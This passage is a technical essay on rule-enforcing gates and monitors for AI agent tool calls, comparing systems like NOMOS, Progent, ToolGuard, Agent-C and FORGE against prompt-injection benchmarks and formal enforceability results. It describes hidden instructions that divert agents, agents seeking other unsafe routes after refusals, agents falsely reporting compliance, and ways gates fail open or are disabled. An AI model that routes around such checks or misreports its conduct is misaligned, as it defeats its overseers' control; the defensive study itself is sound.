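The figures also depend on how one reads the policy. It requires explicit confirmation before a change, but a customer might say yes once to a list of several changes. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that one yes is enough, though someone only reading the policy can leave the question open. If one yes is enough, the airline rate without the gate is 36.8 per cent instead of 66.3, and the retail rate is 13.6 per cent. The gate still reduces these rates, to 2.6 per cent for airline and 5.3 per cent for retail.

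Even the hand-written rules contained a mistake. The airline doesn't let customers change basic economy flights, but it does let them upgrade the cabin. One tool handles both kinds of change, and both NOMOS and the hand-written rules blocked it for every basic economy booking. As a result, when the researchers compared the two sets of rules, the hand-written set matched all 228 refusals that NOMOS would have made on the recorded airline calls. The researchers found the false blocks only when they gave a model the full policy and the conversations and asked it to judge the refusals.

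### When the legitimate task resembles the attack

Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the emails, files and messages an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. They knew the attacks when they wrote these policies, so this test is less independent than the airline and retail ones.

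Most of the resulting rules check whether the user named the target of an action, such as a payee, a channel or an email address. If the target appears only in a document or message, the gate refuses the action.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without gate | With gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
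| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The Slack result came from repairing a prohibition that depended on a missing fact. The first version of the rules forbade messages to unknown recipients, and its condition checked an argument called `recipient`. The model had attached this rule to tools without that argument, including the one for posting in a channel. The condition was therefore always false, so the rule never blocked anything, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 trials.

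NOMOS's check found the mismatch and substituted a broader condition that applies to any argument naming a target. No attacks got through after that, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. For example, a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent finds the article's link in a message, as it would an attacker's link, so the rule treats both links the same way.

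Bank customers mostly pay people they have named or paid before, so the same kind of rule interferes much less with legitimate tasks there. The 8.3-point fall in banking could be due to chance, because there were only 16 tasks.

The zero for banking includes 8 trials, out of 288, in which the agent followed a hostile instruction but sent the money to someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker didn't get the money. The user hadn't asked for the payments, but the gate's rule allowed them because the policy did.

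### Progent writes a policy for each task

NOMOS writes its rules once, from the organisation's policy. Progent has a language model write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request. If the task is to summarise emails, the policy might permit reading emails but not sending them.

The agent may learn during the task that it needs another tool, so the model can propose changes to the policy. An attacker's text could influence those proposals. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical statements hold, to compare the old policy with the new one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

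*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change needs approval. The solver can prove that a change adds no permissions, but not that the first policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar point about Progent's hand-written policies, whose guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete.

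Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even with every proposed expansion approved. Yu and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with their own smaller model:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
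| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent were in two tasks where the user asked the AI to pay a bill. The user hadn't given the account number, so a policy based on the request could not identify the right account, and Progent let the attacker's number through. NOMOS blocked that number because it appeared in neither the user's messages nor the transaction history. In one of the two tasks, NOMOS also blocked the real payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

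One system's developers ran this small comparison, and the difference in tasks completed when there was no attack could be chance. The comparison also used the smaller model to write Progent's policies, while Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o.

### Guard code checked by tests

NOMOS can only use conditions from its fixed list. ToolGuard, introduced in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), has a model write the gate's code, so a rule can use any condition a programmer could express. The model first matches policy passages to tools and invents example requests that follow or break each rule. It turns these examples into tests, then writes a function to check each rule and revises the function until it passes the tests or the attempts run out.

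The researchers wrote 61 tests by hand to measure the quality of the code. The best model's code passed an average of 82 per cent of them when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75 per cent when a model had done so. Code can therefore pass the generated tests and still be wrong. The same process writes the tests and the code, so if the model misreads the policy at the start, the error can appear in both.

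The finished guards still raised average success from 45.0 to 68.5 per cent on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7 to 50.0 per cent. But the agent scores well on these tasks by refusing, so the results don't measure how often the guards block legitimate requests.

Kang and colleagues later tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks with newer models, counting a task as passed only if all four attempts succeeded. With the guards, GPT-5.4's score rose from 46 to 52 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 48 to 44 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72 to 58. The guards blocked between 71 and 79 per cent of attempted changes. On the 26 tasks that require a change, Sonnet's score fell from 50.0 to 19.2 per cent.

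Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard with their own competing system, using guards that could not read the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues had designed ToolGuard's guards to use the conversation, for example to check whether a customer had agreed to a cancellation. The newer results may therefore understate what the method can do, but they still show that a guard can lower the score of a model that already follows the policy fairly well.

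### Rules written by people and by a model

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with rules from both kinds of author. With rules written by people, a simulated household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions in the test, which covered ten categories such as fire and electric shock. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The researchers had written these rules from descriptions of the same dangers, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would work against dangers they had not thought of.

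Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules from examples. Its rules caught 87.26 per cent of risky programs in a test of coding agents and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the robot, they report that the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of risky cases, but they also call this figure the precision and give a recall of 70.96 per cent. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the true miss rate is unclear.

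The individual mistakes are easier to interpret:

- A rule protecting system files recognised only the files named in the examples.
- A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering plants.
- A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.
- A rule against collisions made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. The rule that people had written adjusted the car's distance from other vehicles instead.

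Each of these rules runs and has none of the structural defects that NOMOS checks for. Finding the mistake in one requires knowing what the rule was for.

### What people still have to review

AgentCore can also translate plain English into Cedar rules. AWS says it then checks them for conditions that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Like the other methods, this leaves some questions to a person:

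| Method | What it checks automatically | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Whether each rule can work with the available tools, and how often it would have refused calls in successful past runs | Whether the condition matches the policy's meaning, and whether rules block each other |
| ToolGuard | Whether the code has type errors and passes the generated tests | Whether the examples behind the tests read the policy correctly |
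| AgentSpec | Whether the rule follows the language's grammar | Whether the trigger, condition and response are right |
| Progent | Whether a change to the policy adds permissions | Whether the first policy is right, and whether to approve an expansion |
| AgentCore | Whether rules match the tools' schemas and contain certain logical faults | Whether the rule says what its author intended |

A reviewer who reads only the finished rules will not notice that they omit a policy clause. NOMOS proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. In ToolGuard, the best model for matching policy to tools found 77 per cent of the relevant passages on average. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore built a review screen that displays the policy document and marks the parts no rule covers yet. An expert can use it to add missing rules before the model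 writes any code, but this step is optional.

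## Which rules a gate can and cannot enforce

A gate cannot enforce some rules, however carefully someone writes them. Suppose the hospital's assistant must never set a pump above the prescribed rate, and must eventually notify the patient's nurse after every change of rate. If it breaks the first rule, the violation appears at a definite point in the log, and nothing that happens later can undo it. But no finite log can prove that the assistant broke the second rule, because it could still notify the nurse later.

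The rate rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation of it shows in a finite history. To put this in symbols, let *P* be the set of all endless sequences of actions that a rule permits. The rule is a safety property if, for every sequence *x* outside *P*,

there is an *n* such that, for every continuation *y*, the sequence *x*₁ *x*₂ … *x*ₙ *y* is also outside *P*.

Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can fix. The notification rule is a liveness property, because any finite history can still be extended to satisfy it. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the notification might matter more to the patient than many safety properties do.

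### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules an execution monitor can enforce. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are execution monitors.

Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about future steps or other ways the run could have gone, so it has to evaluate each run by itself. It has to reject a beginning that breaks the rule even if a later step would repair it, because the program might stop before that step. It also has to reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions, so an execution monitor cannot enforce any other kind of rule exactly.

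In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and stops the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. If the hospital gives the assistant ten minutes to notify the nurse and it fails to do so, the log shows the violation. But the monitor cannot prevent the violation by refusing an action, because the rule is broken by time passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps, because it can stop the program before its next step.

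Rules about what an output reveals are unenforceable for a different reason. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. Monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, so they also block some harmless messages.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

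A monitor that blocks every action never breaks a safety property, so preventing violations cannot be the only test. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, set two conditions. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule, so a missed violation makes the monitor unsound. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule, which a false block fails to do.

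They then let the monitor do more than stop the program. An edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one, or hold actions back and release them later. Their example is a market where every customer who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples. When a customer tries to take apples, the monitor holds that action back until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If the customer never pays, the monitor never releases the apples. For runs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any property this way, provided a program can decide whether a finished run obeys it.

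An edit automaton's extra powers depend on being able to delay permitted actions. If it must let each permitted action through before considering the next, it can enforce only safety properties, like Schneider's monitor, on a program that may do anything in any order. Ligatti and colleagues say this stricter condition is often the right one for interactive programs, in which an action has to return a value before the program continues. Most tool calls work this way, because the agent's next step depends on the result.

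A monitor could return a made-up result while it holds back the real action, but only for some actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of a program that needs the reply to an email. The monitor cannot hold that email back, because no real reply will come until it is sent. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) analyses monitors in a model where every action returns a result. It finds that they can enforce all safety properties and some liveness properties, so the limits are slightly looser than Schneider's.

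Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to gates for AI agents, using the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate in front of an irreversible payment has to decide at once:

- If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back.
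- If it blocks the payment, it also blocks a run in which the confirmation would have come next, which is a false block.

Holding payments back does not always work either. Under Ray's rule, any later confirmation will do. But if each payment needs its own confirmation, payments can overlap forever, with a new one always starting before the previous one is confirmed. The 2005 paper describes the same pattern with resources that a program opens and closes. Some resource is always open, so an edit automaton that has to preserve the order of actions can never safely release everything it has held.

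The hospital can often avoid the problem by changing the rule or the tool. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. Railway changed the tool instead when it added a 48-hour wait before deletions.

### Ray's theorem

Ray proved that a gate can enforce a rule with no misses and no false blocks if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to tell which finite histories still comply with it. The proof assumes that the facts the gate reads are true.

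In symbols, for any rule *P* that permits at least one run,

a deterministic (*T*; Π)-gate can enforce *P* ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

Good(*P*) is the set of finite histories that contain no violation. *T* is the set of tests that the gate can run on its data, such as comparing a number with a limit. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that the gate gets from outside, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. RA[*T*; Π] contains every set of histories that a certain kind of simple machine can recognise. The machine has finitely many states, some storage for values, and counters, which it may keep separately for each customer or account.

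One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the machine alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take the machine into a bad state. For the other direction, suppose that *P* is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless run whose every finite beginning can be extended into a permitted run. The gate must allow every action in the forbidden run, because refusing one would be a false block in a permitted run that begins the same way.

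The theorem takes the facts in Π as true, and it assumes that every action reaches the gate.

### A spending cap

The pump gate decides each call from the call and the current prescription. Other safety properties require the gate to remember earlier calls. Suppose the hospital also has an assistant that pays suppliers, and no supplier may receive more than $1,000 in a day. The assistant proposes three payments to the same supplier:

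| Payment | Already paid today | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Allow |
| $400 | $400 | $800 | Allow |
| $300 | $800 | $1,100 | Block |

Each payment is under $1,000, so a gate that checked only the amount in each call would allow all three. The AgentCore rule that limits a refund to less than $500 would also, on its own, permit ten refunds of $400.

Ray gives the rule for such a cap. If *s* is the amount already paid to recipient *k* on day *w*, the gate allows a new payment *v* only if

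*s*(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the cap. In code, the gate keeps a running total for each supplier and day:

```
def gated_pay(supplier, amount):
    key = (supplier, hospital_clock.today())
    with ledger_lock(key):
        total = ledger.get(key, 0) + amount
        if total > 1000:
            raise ForbiddenAction("daily limit for this supplier")
        ledger[key] = total
        bank.pay(supplier, amount)
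```

The cap holds only if the date comes from a clock that the agent cannot change. Schema validation also has to reject negative amounts, since a payment of −$400 would make room for another $400. The ledger has to survive a restart, or the total goes back to zero. The code updates the ledger before it pays, so if the bank rejects the payment, the total is too high and may cause a false block later. If the code updated the ledger after paying, a crash between the two steps could leave the total too low and cause a miss.

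The rule also limits only the amount paid to each supplier, so an assistant could still pay $1,000 to each of 50 suppliers. Limiting the overall total would require another counter.

Before deploying a rule like this, its author might want software to check whether it can ever refuse anything. Ray proved that a program can always check this for a class of rules that includes spending caps, quotas and bans on sending after a user has withdrawn permission. The counters in these rules only go up, and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. If a policy language allows two counters that can also go down and that rules can test for zero, no program can check every rule. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so checking every rule would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no program can do. A gate can still enforce rules that use such counters.

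### Rules about order

"Authenticate the customer before opening an order" is also a safety property, because the violation shows as soon as the agent opens an order without authentication. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. For an online shop, the agent may call `get_order_details` only after successfully calling a tool that finds the customer's user ID from an email address. The order must also exist and belong to that customer. Without the ownership condition, a customer could authenticate as themselves and then read someone else's order.

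Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call, its result and the relevant state of the tools. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a copy of the trace, turns the rules into logical formulas and has a solver check whether the longer trace still complies. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate new calls until one complies or the retries run out. With open-weight models, it can go back to the part of the call that caused the violation, such as one argument. The companies behind closed models do not give access to the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has those models rewrite the whole call.

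Kamath and colleagues tested it on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark in the airline experiment:

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C's design guarantees 100 per cent conformance to the rules it enforces, so the share of completed tasks is more informative. That share rose slightly for both models, which suggests that the rules did not block much legitimate work. Open-weight models conformed 37.8 per cent of the time on average without a guardrail, 82.3 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

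The tests also included DynaGuard, which has a model judge the agent's output against the policy. In one task, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent disclosed the order details without authenticating the customer. Checking whether the agent had authenticated the customer required only a record of earlier calls, not judgement.

### Information that passes between agents

Some rules depend on where the content of an action came from. For example, one hospital agent might read a patient's record and a document from an outside company, then send a summary to a second agent, which emails it to an outside address. The second agent never opened the record or the document, so a gate that checks only that agent's tool calls has no basis for blocking the email.

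Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor that can follow information along such a route. They first called it PCAS and have since renamed it FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A message from one agent to another gets an arrow too. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones:

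```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on untrusted input, directly or through other events. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`. The last line blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and a secret. In the hospital, both labels would pass from the files through the summary to the email.

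The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts in the graph are accurate. A missing arrow can let a forbidden action through, and an unnecessary one can block a permitted action. FORGE errs towards extra arrows by treating everything a model writes as dependent on every message in the history the model received. Once an agent has read an untrusted document, all its later output is tainted for as long as the document stays in that history. This is the stricter rule that Schneider described, which refuses messages that might contain a secret as well as those that do.

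In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, a document contained instructions to send top-secret files to an attacker. With only a warning in the prompt, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed the harmless task in all five. In another test, on a multi-agent system for studying drug safety, agents with instructions in the prompt made 40 unauthorised accesses to data from the US Food and Drug Administration across 15 trials, while agents with FORGE made none. With FORGE, all 15 answers were still correct, but the runs took about 20 per cent longer.

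Larger tests give a better idea of how gates affect ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, averaged over three leading models, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on shop tasks. On AgentDojo, where the prompt repeated the user's request both with and without FORGE, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. But it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. NOMOS's rules for Slack had a similar drawback.

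*Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an earlier result for PCAS, in which compliance rose from 48 to 93 per cent with no violations in monitored runs. The remaining 7 per cent presumably reflects tasks that the agents failed without violating a rule.

Sometimes the facts in the graph are uncertain. For example, an agent might try to remove the private details from a file, merge it with another file and send the result. Whether the file is still sensitive depends on how well the removal worked. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives each starting fact a probability and calculates the probability that the final file is sensitive. Someone still has to set the probability above which the gate refuses.

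### Rules that need judgement

Ray's example of a rule that needs judgement is that an assistant must not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Code can check the list, but no fixed pattern can catch every form of personal data, which includes phrases like "the teacher in room 12 who had the transplant". A gate for this rule therefore needs a learned judge, a model that decides whether an action is forbidden.

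A judge usually gives each action a score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of forbidden actions that the gate allows) but increases the false-block rate (the share of permitted actions that it blocks). Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to show that there is a lowest possible false-block rate for any miss rate. Changing the threshold or combining judges cannot push the false-block rate below that minimum at the same miss rate unless the gate also gets more information about the action.

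How bad the trade-off is depends heavily on the judge. Ray had four versions of an older open model, Qwen 2.5, score 60 tool calls, and set each threshold to keep misses at or below 10 per cent:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 4% |

The smallest judge met the target only by blocking everything. In a harder test on 132 instructions from AgentDojo without their surrounding context, Gemma 2 9B kept misses to about 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of the permitted instructions.

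The judge also needs to account for where an instruction came from. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call's instruction came from the user and the other's came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give it. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

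Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee takes many examples of violations. Ray's method ranks *n* known violations by score and sets the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1) × δ from the bottom, rounded down, where δ is the target miss rate. A 5 per cent target needs at least 19 examples. With 17, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to 0, so no threshold qualifies and the gate blocks everything. This happened to all 23 judges in the AgentDojo test. To keep the risk for a whole run of 20 actions below 5 per cent, the method divides the target by 20, which raises the minimum to 399 examples. Setting the threshold on whole runs avoids that division but requires complete runs similar to future ones.

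Both methods assume that future violations resemble the examples. Altered text can mislead a judge, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

Using the judge for as little of the rule as possible reduces false blocks. In the email rule, the gate can allow any message to an approved recipient without running the judge, so the judge can wrongly block only the remaining messages. The hospital could also choose a stricter rule that code can check, such as refusing every email to an unapproved address from an agent that has opened a patient's record. The gate would then refuse some harmless emails, but the hospital could predict which ones.

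### 949 episodes with and without a gate

Ray also tested judges inside running agents. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, attempted AgentDojo tasks while hidden instructions tried to divert it. It ran 949 episodes without a gate and the same 949 with each of two gates:

| | No gate | Gate with 7B judge | Gate with 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
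| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge stopped nearly all attacks, but it also refused most of the agent's calls. In the office-work setting, no attack succeeded in 560 episodes even without a gate. The gate still blocked 85 per cent of calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

Much of the protection came from how often the gate blocked calls. If each attack had needed just one call, a gate that refused calls at random, at the same rate as the 3B gate in each setting, would have stopped about 31 of the 45 attacks and let about 14 through. The judge let only 4 through.

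The gate with the 7B judge had little downside, but its reduction in attacks could be due to chance after accounting for differences between settings. The table does not show that the smaller judge is better, because the two gates used different thresholds. Both judges are also far weaker than current models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a gate built today would perform.

### Why ungated logs cannot predict gated runs

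After a refusal, an agent may try something else, so its later proposals can differ from those it would have made without the gate. To measure this, Ray ran 389 of the episodes again and compared the outcome of each one with and without a gate:

| | Gate with 7B judge | Gate with 3B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded only without the gate | 29 | 34 |
| Attack succeeded only with the gate | 22 | 5 |

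Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate to refusals that led the agent to take a different path. Some may instead reflect ordinary variation between runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in these settings in the original test and 38 in a repeat with the same set-up.

Ray also proves a limit that does not depend on these counts. No method based only on ungated logs and the judge's scores can determine, for every possible agent, how many permitted actions a gate would have to block to prevent all violations. For example, two hospital assistants could have identical logs without a gate but respond differently when a gate refuses an infusion rate that is too high. One might ask a nurse for help, while the other tries to deliver the same dose through a second pump. The ungated logs contain no refusals, so they cannot show this difference.

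This limits what developers can learn from replaying a rule over old conversations, as NOMOS does, or from AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode. Developers have to run the agent with the gate on to find out how many tasks it will complete.

An agent that reacts to refusals is a more serious problem for a judge than for an exact rule. Ray's theorem about exact rules holds for any sequence of proposals, so such an agent can waste time but cannot get a forbidden action through. A judge can mistakenly allow a forbidden action, and each new attempt after a refusal is another chance for that to happen.

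## What happens after the error is raised

When the pump gate blocks a call for 6 ml of morphine per hour, the pump keeps running at its old rate and the harness receives a `ForbiddenAction` error. The nurse is still waiting, and the agent will probably propose another action. Whoever writes the harness has to decide in advance what happens next, because a poor choice can cause more harm than the forbidden action would have. The harness can stop the run, tell the model why the call was blocked, carry out a safer action instead, ask a person, or hand over to a backup controller.

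### Stopping the run

In Python, an error that no code catches ends the program. For the assistant that pays the hospital's suppliers, this is often the right result, because an invoice can wait until someone has read the log. Stopping is safe if the system can go without control until a person arrives.

Ending the run after an error is less safe halfway through a job. Suppose the assistant is moving a patient from one pump to another and has already stopped the first when the gate rejects the rate for the second. If the run ends there, the patient gets no drug. A programmer can avoid this by making the software check every step of the transfer before it carries out the first.

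### Telling the model why

The harness can also return the refusal as the result of the tool call:

```
def run_set_rate(text):
    try:
        gated_set_rate(text)
    except (MalformedCall, ForbiddenAction) as refusal:
        return "Refused, pump unchanged: " + str(refusal)
    return "Pump changed"
```

The model receives the reason and can propose a permitted rate or explain the problem to the nurse. Guardrails, OpenAI's library for adding checks to programs built on its models, returns the reason to the model by default when a tool call fails a check. The library's *Quickstart* also describes a setting, `block_on_tool_violations=True`, that halts the run instead.

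*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a gate called JevAct. Code checks facts in the tools' records, and a learned judge answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. If either finds a problem, JevAct discards the tool call, adds the reason to the agent's prompt, and lets the agent try again. On telecom support tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight models, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Much of that gain may come from a separate check that stops agents from giving up too early. On airline tasks, where the gate mainly checks changes to bookings, the share rose for four models and fell for two.

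An agent may keep proposing the same forbidden call, so the harness needs a limit on retries and a rule for what happens at the limit. JevAct sends a call that changes data back for revision up to twice, then executes the next proposal without checking it. This prevents a mistaken judge from blocking the agent forever, but it also lets a forbidden call through even if the code has found a definite violation. After the second refusal, JevAct tells the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again, but nothing else stops the agent from making the call. A hospital would want the system to halt or call a nurse at the limit.

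If the gate uses a learned judge, retries also add risk. Suppose the judge misses 5 per cent of forbidden calls and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is then 14 per cent after 3 attempts and 51 per cent after 14. A judge will often score an identical call the same way each time, so the risk comes mainly from calls the agent has reworded. The limit should therefore count refusals across the whole run, regardless of wording or tool.

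### Agents that look for another route

When a command returns an error, a coding agent normally tries another. Users want this, but it is a problem when the error is a refusal. In one study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, a verifier blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that handled customers' transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding rests on a single study.

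In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, the gates raised task success. This may be because a refusal helps when there is a permitted way to finish the task and the message points to it. If there is no permitted way, an agent that keeps trying can only try forbidden ones. In Ray's tests, too, refusals seem to have led some agents to take a worse approach.

The error message can say that the refusal is policy and that the agent should report back instead of trying other means. This will help with many models, but it is still a prompt-level instruction. The harness can enforce a stronger limit by withdrawing permissions after a refusal. For example, until a nurse has looked at the case, the hospital's assistant might be able to read records but not change anything.

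### Carrying out a safer action instead

If the limit is 4 ml per hour and the assistant asks for 6, the harness could set the pump to 4. Control engineers often do something similar. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one:

*u*(actual) = the safe *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*(desired)‖².

For a single number with an upper limit, this is just `min(requested, limit)`.

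Replacing a forbidden output with the nearest allowed value suits steering and thrust, where slightly less of something is still roughly what the controller wanted. It is much less suitable for a drug pump. If a doctor has set a maximum rate of 4, nobody has decided that 4 is the right rate for this patient now. A request for 600 would also become 4, although it probably means that the model has confused two units or two patients, and a nurse should be told. Some actions, such as deleting a database, have no close substitute.

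A substitution also has to appear in the tool's result. If the assistant requests a pump setting of 6 and the harness sets it to 4 but returns only "Done", the assistant may write 6 in the patient's chart, and the next decision will be based on the wrong figure.

### Asking a person

Asking a person works if the system will stay safe while it waits and the person can judge the action. The request should show the actual arguments of the call and the rule it broke rather than the agent's own summary, because agents in the handbook tests often wrongly reported that they had followed the rules.

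Every request also needs a time limit and a default action, because sometimes nobody will reply. For a payment, the default can be refusal. For a patient in pain, the harness might have to call a second nurse. People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them, and the gate then adds delay but little protection.

### Errors that the program swallows

All these responses depend on the error reaching the code that handles it. Programmers often write general handlers to keep a service running through minor faults:

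```
try:
    check_rate(call)
except Exception:
    log.warning("rate check failed")
pump.set_rate(call.patient, call.drug, call.ml_per_hour)
```

`ForbiddenAction` is a subclass of `Exception`, so this handler catches it along with network faults. The handler would log each violation, but the pump would still carry out the forbidden action.

The pump gate is safer because the check and the action are in the same function, so a handler further out cannot let the action through. The handler can still hide the refusal, though. If it returns "Done", the assistant will tell the nurse that the rate has changed.

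Some errors come from the tool rather than the gate. If `pump.set_rate` reports that the connection timed out, the pump's rate may already have changed. Sending the same rate again does no harm, but resending a payment could pay a supplier twice. The harness therefore needs to distinguish a refusal, where nothing has happened, from a fault with an unknown outcome. `run_set_rate` does this by catching only the two kinds of refusal. Any other error stops the run unless a caller catches it.

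An error can also disappear because Python never runs the check. Suppose a programmer writes the rule as an assertion:

```
def gated_set_rate(text):
    call = parse_set_rate(text)
    limit = prescribed_maximum(call.patient, call.drug)
    assert limit is not None and call.ml_per_hour <= limit
    pump.set_rate(call.patient, call.drug, call.ml_per_hour)
```

With a limit of 4, a call for 6 fails under the ordinary `python` command. The optimised mode, `python -O`, removes the `assert` line, so the pump changes to 6. The environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` has the same effect, so one line in a deployment script can turn off the gate without changing its code. Tests that run in ordinary mode will still pass. A hospital can guard against this by having the deployed program send a forbidden call to a dummy pump at start-up and refuse to run if the call succeeds.

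### When the gate cannot run its check

A gate that has crashed or lost its connection to the records must either allow all actions (fail-open) or refuse them all (fail-closed). Product names for these modes can be misleading.

As of November 2025, OpenAI's Guardrails library labelled a fail-open setting "Fail-Safe Mode (Default)", nearly the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "fail-safe defaults". If a check could not run, for example because its configuration named a nonexistent model, the library returned `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as for a check that had run and found nothing wrong, and the program continued. A misspelt model name could therefore disable a check on every request while the application seemed to work normally. To make such failures raise an error, a developer had to set `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, which OpenAI called "Fail-Secure Mode".

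Defaults change between versions. Developers can check what their version does by entering a false model name in a test and seeing whether the request goes through.

The approval feature in OpenAI's Agents SDK is fail-closed in this respect: if no reviewer is available, the paused call never runs.

Which design is better depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the share of calls during an outage that the policy forbids, *M* the cost of a miss and *B* the cost of a false block. A fail-open gate costs *pM* per call on average, and a fail-closed gate costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Fail-open is cheaper if

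*pM* < (1 − *p*)*B*.

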